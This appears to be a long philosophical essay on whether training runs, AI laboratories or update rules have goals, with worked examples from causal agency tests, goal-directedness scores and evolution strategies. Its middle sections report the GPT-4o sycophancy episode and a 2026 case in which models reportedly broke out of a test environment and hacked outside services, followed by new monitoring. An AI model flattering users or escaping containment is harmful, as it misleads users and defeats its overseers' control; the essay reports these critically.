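*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that could in principle settle where the agent is. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe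 were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has been able to learn this will go left. It will also change direction if the ice gets so bad that it usually slips.

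To represent this, Kenton and colleagues draw two layers of variables. One contains the events of a single trial, and the other contains the rules that govern those events. In most causal models the rules are independent of one another. An agent's rule for choosing, by contrast, depends on the rules that determine what its choices lead to. The same kind of graph for the drawer-opening robot looks like this:

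```
One attempt:      movement  →  drawer position  →  reward
                     ↑                ↑               ↑
Rules:            policy       drawer mechanics   reward function

During training:  drawer mechanics  →  policy
                  reward function   →  policy

After training:   no arrow into the policy
```

The arrows into the policy come from experiments. If engineers fit a drawer that opens by pushing and train the robot again, they get a different policy, so the graph has an arrow from the drawer mechanics to the policy. If they make the reward independent of the drawer's position, changing the drawer mechanics no longer changes the trained policy, so the open drawer was only a means to reward. Changing the reward function does change the policy, even though nothing in the graph comes after reward. The procedure therefore labels the movement a decision and the reward a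 utility, something the agent values for its own sake.

Whether a borderline system counts as an agent depends on whether one includes the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a heater altered so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with its creation process counts as an agent. Similarly, they say that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because it stops adapting once training ends. They add that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

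This supports looking beyond the trained model, but it doesn't yet favour the developers over the learner. The process that creates a thermostat consists of people, whereas a robot can adapt to a new drawer through its update rule alone. Three changes help to distinguish between the candidates.

| Change | Released robot with fixed weights | Training run alone | Training run with its engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
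| The drawer now opens by pushing | Keeps pulling | Learns to push, if it sometimes pushes | Learns to push, with demonstrations if it never does |
| A fault reverses the drawer sensor | Keeps opening drawers | Learns to leave them closed, if it sometimes does | Engineers repair the sensor |
| Customers now want closed drawers | Keeps opening drawers | Keeps opening drawers | Engineers change the reward function |

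The run and the engineers respond to the faulty sensor in opposite ways, so if the run has an objective, it isn't theirs. Kenton and colleagues also warn that the labels "decision" and "utility" depend on which variables a graph includes. If the graph leaves out the thing an agent really values, the procedure will label that thing's direct causes as utilities. A graph that ends at the reward can therefore make reward look like the final goal, when the engineers want it only as a means to a useful robot.

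The test sets a fairly low bar for agency, because it compares behaviour after learning has settled, regardless of how the system adapted. A two-armed bandit learner passes if it eventually switches arms after someone swaps the rewards, even though it only reinforces what it happened to try. The proof that the procedure finds the right graph also assumes that agents always choose the best available policy, which is often untrue in real training runs. For example, the robot that always opens the drawer never adapts when engineers edit its reward function mid-run, but it would learn the new task if they restarted training from scratch.

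### Whether a laboratory is an agent

Developers rarely work alone, so the view needs an account of how a group can have goals. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List builds on his earlier work with Philip Pettit and gives three conditions for an intentional agent. It must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to pursue what it would like in light of how it represents things. He thinks firms, courts and states can meet these conditions, but the people who happen to be walking on a street at the same time do not. Workers on strike don't meet them either, in his view, because each remains a separate agent even though they act together.

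List argues that we should take group agents literally because social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without ascribing goals to them. If an ascription is indispensable to a good explanation, we have provisional grounds for thinking it true. Dennett holds that a system is an agent if people can usefully interpret it as one, whereas List treats successful interpretation only as evidence that the system meets the three conditions.

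An AI laboratory does well on this test. Its staff share aims at least on paper, such as those in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. The laboratory has a procedure for deciding which models to release, gathers evidence about its models, and can reverse a decision when the evidence changes. The staff may disagree about the company's direction, but List doesn't count this against group agency as long as ascribing goals to the group still explains what it does.

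A laboratory's decisions can also differ from those of the people in it. Suppose three managers agree to release a model only if it is both safe and useful. One thinks it is both, another thinks it is safe but not useful, and the third thinks it is useful but not safe. If they vote on each criterion separately, the model passes both by two votes to one and the laboratory releases it, although two of the three managers think it shouldn't. List cites formal results of this sort to argue that a group's attitudes aren't simply the majority view of its members on each question. What a laboratory wants can therefore differ from what its developers want.

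None of List's conditions requires the training run to be part of the group. A ferry company may be a group agent, but its ships are not members of it. The same seems true of a laboratory and its update rule. However, the Institute for Ethics in AI's Oxford workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* addressed whether AI systems could become members of group agents, which is an open question once they do some of the developers' work.

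### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts, and the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update came about.

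OpenAI's reinforcement learning for such updates combines several reward signals. This update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's posts don't give the weights of the signals, but invented numbers can illustrate their effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the signal from users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. In both cases, the same update rule makes the higher-scoring answer more likely.

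OpenAI released the update after testing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style. OpenAI chose to follow the test results over these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

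The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user tests looked good.

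Neither account describes a fault in the optimizer. It strengthened the responses that scored well, as it does in a successful update, but the developers judged the result a failure by a standard that the combined reward didn't capture. They then restored the old version, which wasn't a training step. OpenAI therefore had the goal of making a model that serves users without flattering them. If anything had the goal of a high combined score, it was the training run.

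The episode gives less support to the idea that the whole loop reliably pursues the developers' goals. OpenAI gave too much weight to users' immediate approval when it chose to release the model, much as its reward function had in training. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a collection of outside reactions, quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, as saying that including thumbs-up data at all is risky. Someone who had predicted the model's behaviour from OpenAI's stated goals would have been wrong. Between inspections, the reward function is a better predictor of what a run will produce than the developers' intentions.

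### The pause of August 2026

OpenAI's developers corrected GPT-4o after releasing it, but in the summer of 2026 they stopped training before they had a finished model to judge. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July the company's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might be dangerously capable at cyberattacks.

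OpenAI announced on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold while staff used smaller runs to look for evidence that the models would behave as intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place.

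Here the developers weighed training progress against another concern. OpenAI says that the new controls caused great cost and delay, and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors. An update rule can't make such a trade-off unless someone puts it into the loss. Engineers can write a stopping rule into the training process in advance, but in this case OpenAI set new conditions for continuing in response to what had happened.

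OpenAI itself gave the reasons for the pause, and a company might also pause to protect its reputation or avoid legal trouble. Any of these motives would still belong to the company rather than the run. However, the new monitoring makes the line between the company and the run less sharp, because a standing procedure has replaced part of the judgement about whether to continue. Automated detectors now inspect the models' activity and alert staff to serious problems, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

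### Whether one can draw the boundary anywhere

A critic can object that adding a person to almost anything produces a system with goals. A carpenter and a hammer together have the goal of building a shed, but we learn nothing about the hammer from this. By the same reasoning, the system could also include the power station that supplies the computers, or the users who press the thumbs-up button.

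Kenton and colleagues concede part of this, saying that the choice of variables can affect whether their procedure finds an agent. The procedure can also merge separate agents. In one of their examples, a human and a robot assistant share the same utility, and the procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. A laboratory and its training run could look like one agent for a similar reason if the reward function matched what the laboratory wanted.

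But drawing the boundary too tightly can also be a mistake. Kenton and colleagues describe a learner with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts their reward. The actor only follows the critic's predictions, and the critic's only goal is to predict accurately. A graph that treats the critic as the sole agent implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, but the two parts together are. Kenton and colleagues accept both a detailed graph with two agents and a coarser graph with one.

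So the boundary isn't entirely arbitrary, because some ways of drawing it lead to wrong predictions. Counting the engineers as part of a training run changes the prediction about how it would respond to a faulty sensor, since they would repair the sensor, but counting the power station doesn't. Users are a harder case, because their feedback helped OpenAI recognise the problem with GPT-4o, but they didn't decide what to do about it.

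The goal also depends on the developers rather than on the algorithm they use. If the engineers replaced gradient descent with an evolution strategy, or programmed the robot by hand, they would still be trying to get drawers open. If a new team wanted closed drawers, the same update rule would work equally well. This favours a narrower version of the view, on which the developers or their laboratory have the goals and the training run is one of their means. Saying that the loop "as a whole" has goals is acceptable as a description of how those people pursue them, but it does not identify a further agent.

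### Who is responsible for what training yields

Attributing goals to the whole loop may make it harder to hold anyone responsible, because each person in it can blame the others. List discusses the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in the English Channel, which killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Philosophers call such a shortfall a responsibility gap.

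Training seems to raise the same problem. List quotes Andreas Matthias's argument that the makers of learning machines can't predict what the machines will do and so can't be held responsible for it. List doubts that unpredictability is enough to excuse them. The doubt is reasonable, since developers choose a method whose results they can't fully foresee, and they can test what it produces before releasing it.

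List argues that people may be responsible for what a group or an AI system does because they knowingly carried out the action, authorized it, or designed the organization or system that produced it. In the case of GPT-4o, some people designed the new mix of reward signals and others authorized the release despite the testers' doubts. These roles remain distinct even if everyone is counted as part of one loop. The update rule held none of these roles, so it doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility.

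If the individual shares still don't add up to the whole harm, the company itself may be responsible for the rest. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that a group that qualifies as a moral agent can bear responsibility beyond that of its members, which would support holding corporations liable in civil and even criminal law. He also proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can function as a moral agent or some arrangement transfers liability for its actions. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI to function as a moral agent is too onerous, and that transferring liability plausibly fills a responsibility gap only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible.

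A laboratory that trains and releases a model supplies such grounds through its own decisions. OpenAI accepted this for GPT-4o when it wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was ultimately its responsibility. But it used "we" throughout both accounts, and an outsider can't learn from them who decided to overrule the testers.

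## Whether going down a loss is enough for having a goal

A ball released inside a bowl of thick honey rolls to the bottom at a speed roughly proportional to the slope at each point. Gradient descent with very small steps follows the same equation, dθ/dt = −L′(θ). So if going down a loss is enough to give a training run a goal, the ball seems to have one too.

A thrown stone can also sound as if it were aiming at something, because physicists can derive its path from the rule that a quantity called the action takes an extreme value along it. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* recounts that the philosopher Ernest Nagel used such principles to argue that the language of ends doesn't set biology apart, since classical mechanics can be stated in that language too.

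### Bottle caps and livers

Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* raises a similar problem for definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or did something random. A bottle cap would count as an optimizer, because it keeps far more water in the bottle than no cap or a loose one. Filan's liver would count as optimizing his bank balance, though it isn't, because without it he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine a change in its behaviour that would make him much richer. A training run passes the same test, because the loss would be far higher without it, but passing is very little evidence that the run has a goal.

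The test can also miss a process that does optimize. Filan's later essay, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, adapts a type of case from philosophical debates about responsibility, in which a person deliberately does something that would have happened anyway. Suppose a laboratory has a second training run ready to start if the first one fails. The final loss would be just as low without the first run, but the first run still optimizes.

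One reader suggested that the test wrongly counts the cap and the liver as optimizers because each was produced by one, the cap by a designer and the liver by evolution. Filan agreed that this was relevant, but replied that the suggested definition would still connect his liver to an optimizer of his income. Another reader argued that things look like optimizers only while we don't understand them. This reader's example was bubbles in boiling water, which travel along a pressure gradient, grow, split and merge, and look almost alive to someone who doesn't know the physics. Filan answered that he completely understands UCB, an algorithm for bandit problems, and it still seems to him to optimize.

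He thinks the answer depends on a system's internal workings. He counts gradient ascent, the uphill version of gradient descent, as optimization because he can tell that each iteration improves the objective a little, though this holds only when the steps are small enough and the slope is accurate. He later wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had found a definition that avoids his counterexamples and can be checked against a system's internal workings.

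Hubinger and colleagues gave the bottle cap a trivial "behavioral objective", their term for an objective inferred only from what a system does. A training run has one too. For example, with the loss (θ − 3)² and a step size of 1.1, the run diverges, but it perfectly achieves the objective of multiplying θ − 3 by −1.2 at every step. If a diverging run can have a goal in this sense as easily as a converging one, the sense is too weak to be useful.

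### Feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to separate machines with purposes from other machines. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as reaching a particular object. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose built in.

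Such a torpedo, unlike a clock, has negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls the behaviour and corrects it. Gradient descent on (θ − 3)² fits this description exactly, because the slope is proportional to the distance from 3. A language model's training works similarly for each word. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4, the slope of the loss with respect to that word's score is 1/4 − 1, or −0.75. At a probability of 1/2 the slope is −0.5, so the correction shrinks as the error does.

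Feedback can also be too strong. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that follows a moving light, overshoots, receives a stronger signal in the other direction and swings further each time. They compare it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. A step size of 1.1 has the same effect, because each step corrects 220% of the error. The patient still wants to drink, so divergence alone doesn't prove that a run has no goal. But unlike the run, the patient can try another way to drink, such as asking for a straw.

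The account fits less well when a loss has several valleys. Gradient descent responds to the local slope, which is zero at the bottom of every valley, however far away the lowest one is. The account also fits the basic policy-gradient rule poorly. In the two-armed bandit, a reward for the worse arm makes that arm more likely to be chosen, which makes another reward for it more likely. This is closer to positive feedback, which adds to a signal without correcting it, although the average update favours the better arm.

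Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the ball because its behaviour is passive, meaning that the energy comes from outside, whereas a computer draws on its own power supply. But they also class a bird's soaring flight as passive. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde use almost the same example in *Defining Agency* to argue against defining action by the source of its energy. A gliding bird supplies little of the energy for its flight, but it steers with slight movements of its wings, and gliding towards a target seems to be something it does.

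### Many routes to one end

In 1947 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed that the mark of goal-directed behaviour is plasticity, the ability to reach the same end by different routes in different circumstances. Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* bases a more recent definition of teleology on this idea. Nagel put similar weight on persistence, the ability to get back on course after a disturbance. Plasticity and persistence together resemble Flint's definition of an optimizing system, and a ball in a bowl satisfies both criteria.

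Nagel therefore required that the part of a system that makes the correction be able to vary independently of the thing it corrects. A room's temperature doesn't by itself determine whether a heater is on, since someone could disconnect the thermostat and leave the heater running in a hot room. But the ball's position in the bowl physically determines the force that pushes it back.

By this test, gradient descent is more like a thermostat than a ball in a bowl. The parameter and the correction are separate numbers in the computer's memory, and only the program connects them, so a programmer could set θ to 50 and make the next correction 0. This is probably the best argument that training differs in kind from the ball. However, it depends on what one holds fixed, since someone could also replace the bowl with one of another shape. The argument also gives no reason to think training is more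 goal-directed than a thermostat.

### Goals that do not exist

The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out a difficulty for accounts that rely on signals from a goal. A cat may crouch in front of an empty mousehole. It seems to be waiting for a mouse, but a mouse that doesn't exist can't send signals or stand in any relation to the cat. Braithwaite's account also has trouble with this case if the end is catching a mouse, because no route leads to it.

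The same problem arises with losses that have no lowest point. The function L(θ) = e^(−θ), for example, keeps falling as θ grows, so gradient descent increases θ forever, in ever smaller steps, without approaching any particular value. Training a classifier can be like this, because the usual loss reaches zero only if the model gives the correct answer a probability of exactly 1, which would take infinitely large scores. The natural way to explain the cat's behavior is to say that it represents a mouse, whereas the training program represents a way of comparing values of θ but no best value.

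The biologist Daniel McShea avoids the problem by explaining goal-directedness through a larger field that surrounds a thing and guides it from wherever it is. The sound of a ship guides a homing torpedo, and chemical gradients guide cells in a developing embryo. The field has to exist but the apparent target doesn't, so a torpedo can follow the noise of a decoy when there is no ship.

On McShea's account, a loss resembles a field because it has a slope at every value of θ and redirects the parameters after any push. The slope comes from the data and the function someone wrote, not from the parameters it moves. The account therefore supports saying that the parameters move in a directed way, but it places the source of that direction outside them. Taken literally, though, it seems once again to count the ball as goal-directed, because gravity and the bowl also surround and guide the ball.

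### Four tests

A set of tests can compare the cases without first settling on a definition.

| Test | Ball in honey | Thermostat | Gradient descent | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers from a push | Yes, within the bowl | Yes, if the heater is strong enough | Yes, within the same valley | Usually |
| Makes a detour round an obstacle | No | No | No | Often |
| Switches to other means | No | No | No | Often |
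| Responds to a changed goal | Only if someone reshapes the bowl | Yes, if someone turns the dial | Yes, if someone edits the loss | Yes, and can also change the goal unprompted |

The example for the detour is the two-valley loss from earlier without its constant term, L(θ) = (θ² − 1)² + 0.3θ. At θ = 1.5, the loss is 2.01 and the slope is 7.8. With a step size of 0.1, the first step goes to 0.72, and the run then settles near 0.96, where the loss is 0.29. The lower minimum is near −1.04, where the loss is −0.31. The run would have to climb a hump near 0.08, where the loss is 1.01, to get there, but the update rule never goes uphill in steps this small.

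With a step size of 0.2, the first step from 1.5 lands at −0.06, just past the hump, and the run finishes in the lower valley. From θ = 2, the same step size sends the parameter to −2.86 and the run diverges, so the first run is poor evidence that the method can find a way round an obstacle. A ball with little friction could also cross the hump, because it starts higher up, and engineers often add a momentum term to gradient descent to help it cross humps in a similar way. These crossings are not detours in the relevant sense, because the method would have moved in the same way whether or not a better valley lay beyond the hump.

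The thermostat fails the detour test for a similar reason. Some boilers lock after a fault and have to be off for a minute before they will fire again. In a cold room, a simple thermostat keeps calling for heat, so the boiler stays locked. A person who knew about the fault would turn the boiler off for a minute, even though the room would get colder, or could light a fire instead. A plain update rule has only one way of changing θ and keeps using it even when doing so increases the loss.

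The test with a changed goal is of limited use, because even the ball responds in some way. It does show that a thermostat's dial and a program's loss are separate parts that someone can change while leaving the rest alone, whereas the ball has no such part. The response can also be slow or absent, as with the drawer-opening robot that never sampled the newly rewarded behaviour. Gradient descent's results match the thermostat's in every row, so anyone who thinks a thermostat has a goal should say the same of a training run. Someone who thinks a thermostat has no goal would need a further reason to think training has one.

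### Agent or device

Two groups of researchers have tried to turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device description states which output follows each input. An agent description states a goal and assumes that the system usually chooses the best action for reaching it. If M_d and M_g are the probabilities that the two kinds of explanation give to the observed behaviour, and both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

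P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices respond only to the square ahead and the last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The possible agents each want one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more likely, by odds of more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was more likely, by about 900 to one. The agent explanation was also more likely when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon and 36 would have been enough, so an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The method classed a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, even though it might seem to want to avoid walls.

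Orseau and colleagues say a thermostat is on the borderline between device and agent, because the descriptions "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. They class a falling stone as a device. Someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why its path is a parabola.

Gradient descent is more like the stone. Saying that it "wants θ near 3" doesn't explain the size of any step, whereas "subtract a tenth of the slope" predicts the whole run. This would be much the same for a larger network. Orseau and colleagues note that AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go, is natural to describe as an agent because its mechanical description is mostly a huge list of weights. But the update rule that trains a network takes about one line, however many weights it changes. Under their method, a trained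 model could therefore count as an agent and the rule that trained it as a device.

This conclusion assumes that the observer can carry out the rule, which nobody can do in advance for a large network. Orseau and colleagues also consider a version that penalizes descriptions for the computing time they need, and the agent description could fare somewhat better under it.

### Scoring goal-directedness

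MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. One first picks a decision to examine and a utility function that the system might be optimizing. For each level of success, one then constructs the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as not to assume anything beyond that level. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the actual behaviour than a uniformly random guess does. For a single decision with *n* options,

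MEG = max_β E[log π_β(D)] − log(1/*n*),

where D is the decision, the average is over what the system actually does, and β sets how strongly the model behaviour π_β favours high utility.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best model also predicts 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for two options.

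The same calculation works for gradient descent. Suppose θ in the two-valley loss is equally likely to start anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5, and the decision is whether to take a very small step left or right. If the supposed goal is to lower the loss on the next step, the update rule always steps the right way and scores 0.69. If the supposed goal is to get closer to the lowest point, it steps the wrong way from every start between about 0.08 and 0.96, so it is right only about 70% of the time and scores about 0.09. The update rule is therefore as goal-directed as possible towards an immediate improvement, but only weakly goal-directed towards the lowest loss.

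A ball in honey would receive the same scores, so MEG doesn't answer the version of the triviality objection that uses the ball. A rule that always moved uphill would also score 0.69, because MacDermott and colleagues treat reliably bad performance as equally strong evidence that the result was not an accident. They suggest a signed version of MEG for anyone who finds this odd.

MEG has a safeguard against trivial objectives like the bottle cap's. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic behaviour gets the maximum score for a goal about its own actions, so they recommend choosing a goal about something else, such as the state of the surroundings. They also prove that the score is zero for a goal about anything the decisions can't affect. For an update rule, however, the state is the parameters, and each action directly sets their new values. A goal about the state is therefore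 nearly a goal about the actions, which makes the safeguard weaker than it is for a mouse.

In their experiments on a grid with a cliff along one edge, they also enlarged the target area and scored the best policies. The score for the true reward fell as the target grew, because success became weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. This suggests that a low loss on a task almost any network could learn is also weak evidence that the process that produced it was deliberately optimizing.

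### Whether the measurement is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has independently of the model.

One of their weaker examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese, which is close to Scheffler's mousehole. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering looks the same as searching. They conclude that the definition is too permissive unless qualified. But they acknowledge that MEG is zero in this case, which most naturally means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal.

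Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time, and a record of quick victories fits both goals. The same training run could likewise fit "a lower loss", "a lower loss on this batch" or "a lower loss than any other network", which are different goals. They also show that the calculation can become intractable when two mice respond to each other, but this matters more for groups of interacting agents than for a single update rule.

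Looking inside a system may not settle whether it has a goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that goals aren't directly encoded in weights, though they acknowledge that the classifier's limitations might explain the result. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, which makes goals hard to find in raw weights, but a better method of reading them might succeed.

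The argument is weaker against an update rule than against a trained network, because anyone can read the rule. The scores of 0.69 and 0.09 depend on a choice of goal, but two people who use the same goal, starting points and options will get the same score. They may still disagree about which of the two goals should be called the goal of training. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and Orseau and colleagues describe their own probability as subjective.

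### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues ask what a system needs to be an agent, and they take a simple cell as their model. Their three conditions are individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that a system marks itself off from its surroundings through its own activity. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues make a similar point about robots, which usually count as single things because their parts are joined or because their designer judges them as a whole. They argue that if agency depended on an observer to draw the boundary, that observer would need a second observer to draw its own boundary, and so on. A training run fails this condition because engineers decide which processes belong to it, and nothing in the run works to hold it together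 when they pause it, copy it or move it to other machines.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity and isn't only acted on by its surroundings. The activity also has to come from the system as a whole, so the tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease are a doubtful case. Training arguably meets this condition in part. The data don't change the parameters unaided; the program changes them, but it does so by repeating a fixed instruction.

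Normativity means the system regulates its activity by norms, and for Barandiaran and colleagues this regulation helps the system keep itself in existence. A cell, for example, pumps ions out through its membrane and may burst if it stops. The loss sets a standard for a training run, but nothing happens to the run if the loss is high. A diverging run continues until the numbers overflow or someone stops it.

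In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) argues that goals take the place of equilibria in agents. A ball at the bottom of a bowl has reached equilibrium and stops moving, whereas a living cell has to keep itself away from equilibrium to stay alive. Plain gradient descent is like the ball, because at a minimum the slope is zero and it stops changing the parameters.

These conditions are much stricter than the ones AI researchers normally use. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) acknowledges that the field's conditions for agency are looser than those for human agency, and it adopts a functional definition based on the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, which a training process can pass. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that philosophers who start from human intentional action struggle to account for simpler forms of agency. Starting from the cell avoids that problem,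 but the resulting conditions may still be too strict. A robot that planned ahead, made detours and changed its methods could fail all three if its owners maintained it and set its standards, yet it would have goals in any sense that matters for predicting it. Failing Barandiaran's conditions is therefore a weaker reason to deny that training has a goal than failing to make detours or change methods.

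## Whether gradient descent differs from blind variation and selection

Natural selection and gradient descent both tend to improve a score. But selection acts on a mutation only after it has occurred, while gradient descent computes which way to change the parameters before changing them. If this difference affects whether a process pursues goals, someone could deny that evolution pursues any and still say that a training run does. Otherwise, they should give the same answer for both.

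### What "blind" rules out

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. One process produces variants, another tests them, and the variants that pass stay in use. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, a website on systems theory and philosophy, "blind" means that the process producing the variants has no foresight.

A search can be blind without being random. Someone who tries the keys on a ring from left to right is searching blindly if a key's position has nothing to do with whether it fits. Someone who notices that the lock is small and starts with the small keys is searching less blindly. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) describes each idea by how likely a person was to produce it, how useful it proved, and how much the person already knew about its usefulness,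 so on this scheme blindness can come in degrees.

In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether mutation is blind. They grew separate cultures of bacteria and exposed them to a virus. If the virus had caused resistance, every bacterium would have had the same small chance of surviving, and the cultures would have had similar numbers of survivors. If resistance had arisen earlier, while the bacteria were multiplying, the few cultures in which a mutant arose early would have had many survivors, and most would have had few or none. Luria and Delbrück found the second pattern, so the mutations were not a response to the virus.

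One can apply a version of this test to a training program by altering the loss and checking whether the program generates different changes before it has scored any of them.

### Two ways to find the same slope

Backpropagation computes the gradients of a neural network. The program first computes the loss, storing the intermediate results, and then works backwards from the loss to every parameter with the chain rule of calculus. This gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and it takes only as much computation as a few evaluations of the loss, however many parameters there are.

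The loss L = (x − 3)² + (y + 1)² equals 10 at the origin. Its slope there is 2(0 − 3) = −6 for x and 2(0 + 1) = 2 for y, so the gradient is (−6, 2). The signs show that raising x slightly and lowering y slightly would reduce the loss, so the program can choose a direction without computing the loss at any other point.

An evolution strategy is a training method that tries altered copies of the parameters and combines their scores. It can work from the loss values alone, without access to how the loss is computed. For example, it might take steps of 0.1 forwards and backwards along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1).

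| Direction | Loss after a step forwards | Loss after a step backwards | Slope: difference ÷ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 9.62 | 10.42 | −4 |
| (1, −1) | 9.22 | 10.82 | −8 |

Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (−4, −4) and (−8, 8), and the average of these is (−6, 2), the same gradient.

If the 3 in the loss is replaced with −3, backpropagation immediately gives (6, 2), and the next step lowers x. The evolution strategy still tries the same four points, and only their scores change. Its trials are therefore blind in Campbell's sense, unlike gradient descent's steps. But its next move isn't blind, because it uses the four scores. With the original 3, it can move to (0.6, −0.2), a point it has never tried, whereas a method that only kept the best variant would move to (0.1, −0.1).

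Campbell had an answer to examples of non-blind variation. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, which follows a 1974 work of his, accepts that people usually have some idea of what will work, but argues that they owe this knowledge to earlier trial and error. By that reasoning, gradient descent depends indirectly on blind variation, because mathematicians had to try many ideas before they had calculus. Heintz criticizes Campbell for assuming that blind variation and selective retention drive science at all. Even if Campbell was right about the history, a program that applies the chain rule doesn't repeat the trial and error that led to it.

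### The price of blindness

Two directions were enough for two parameters, but a model with *n* parameters needs *n* independent directions. Each direction takes two evaluations of the loss, so a single step with a billion parameters would take two billion evaluations. Using fewer directions makes the estimate less accurate. With 1,000 random directions in a billion dimensions, the estimate is typically more than 89.9 degrees away from the true gradient, so it points only slightly downhill.

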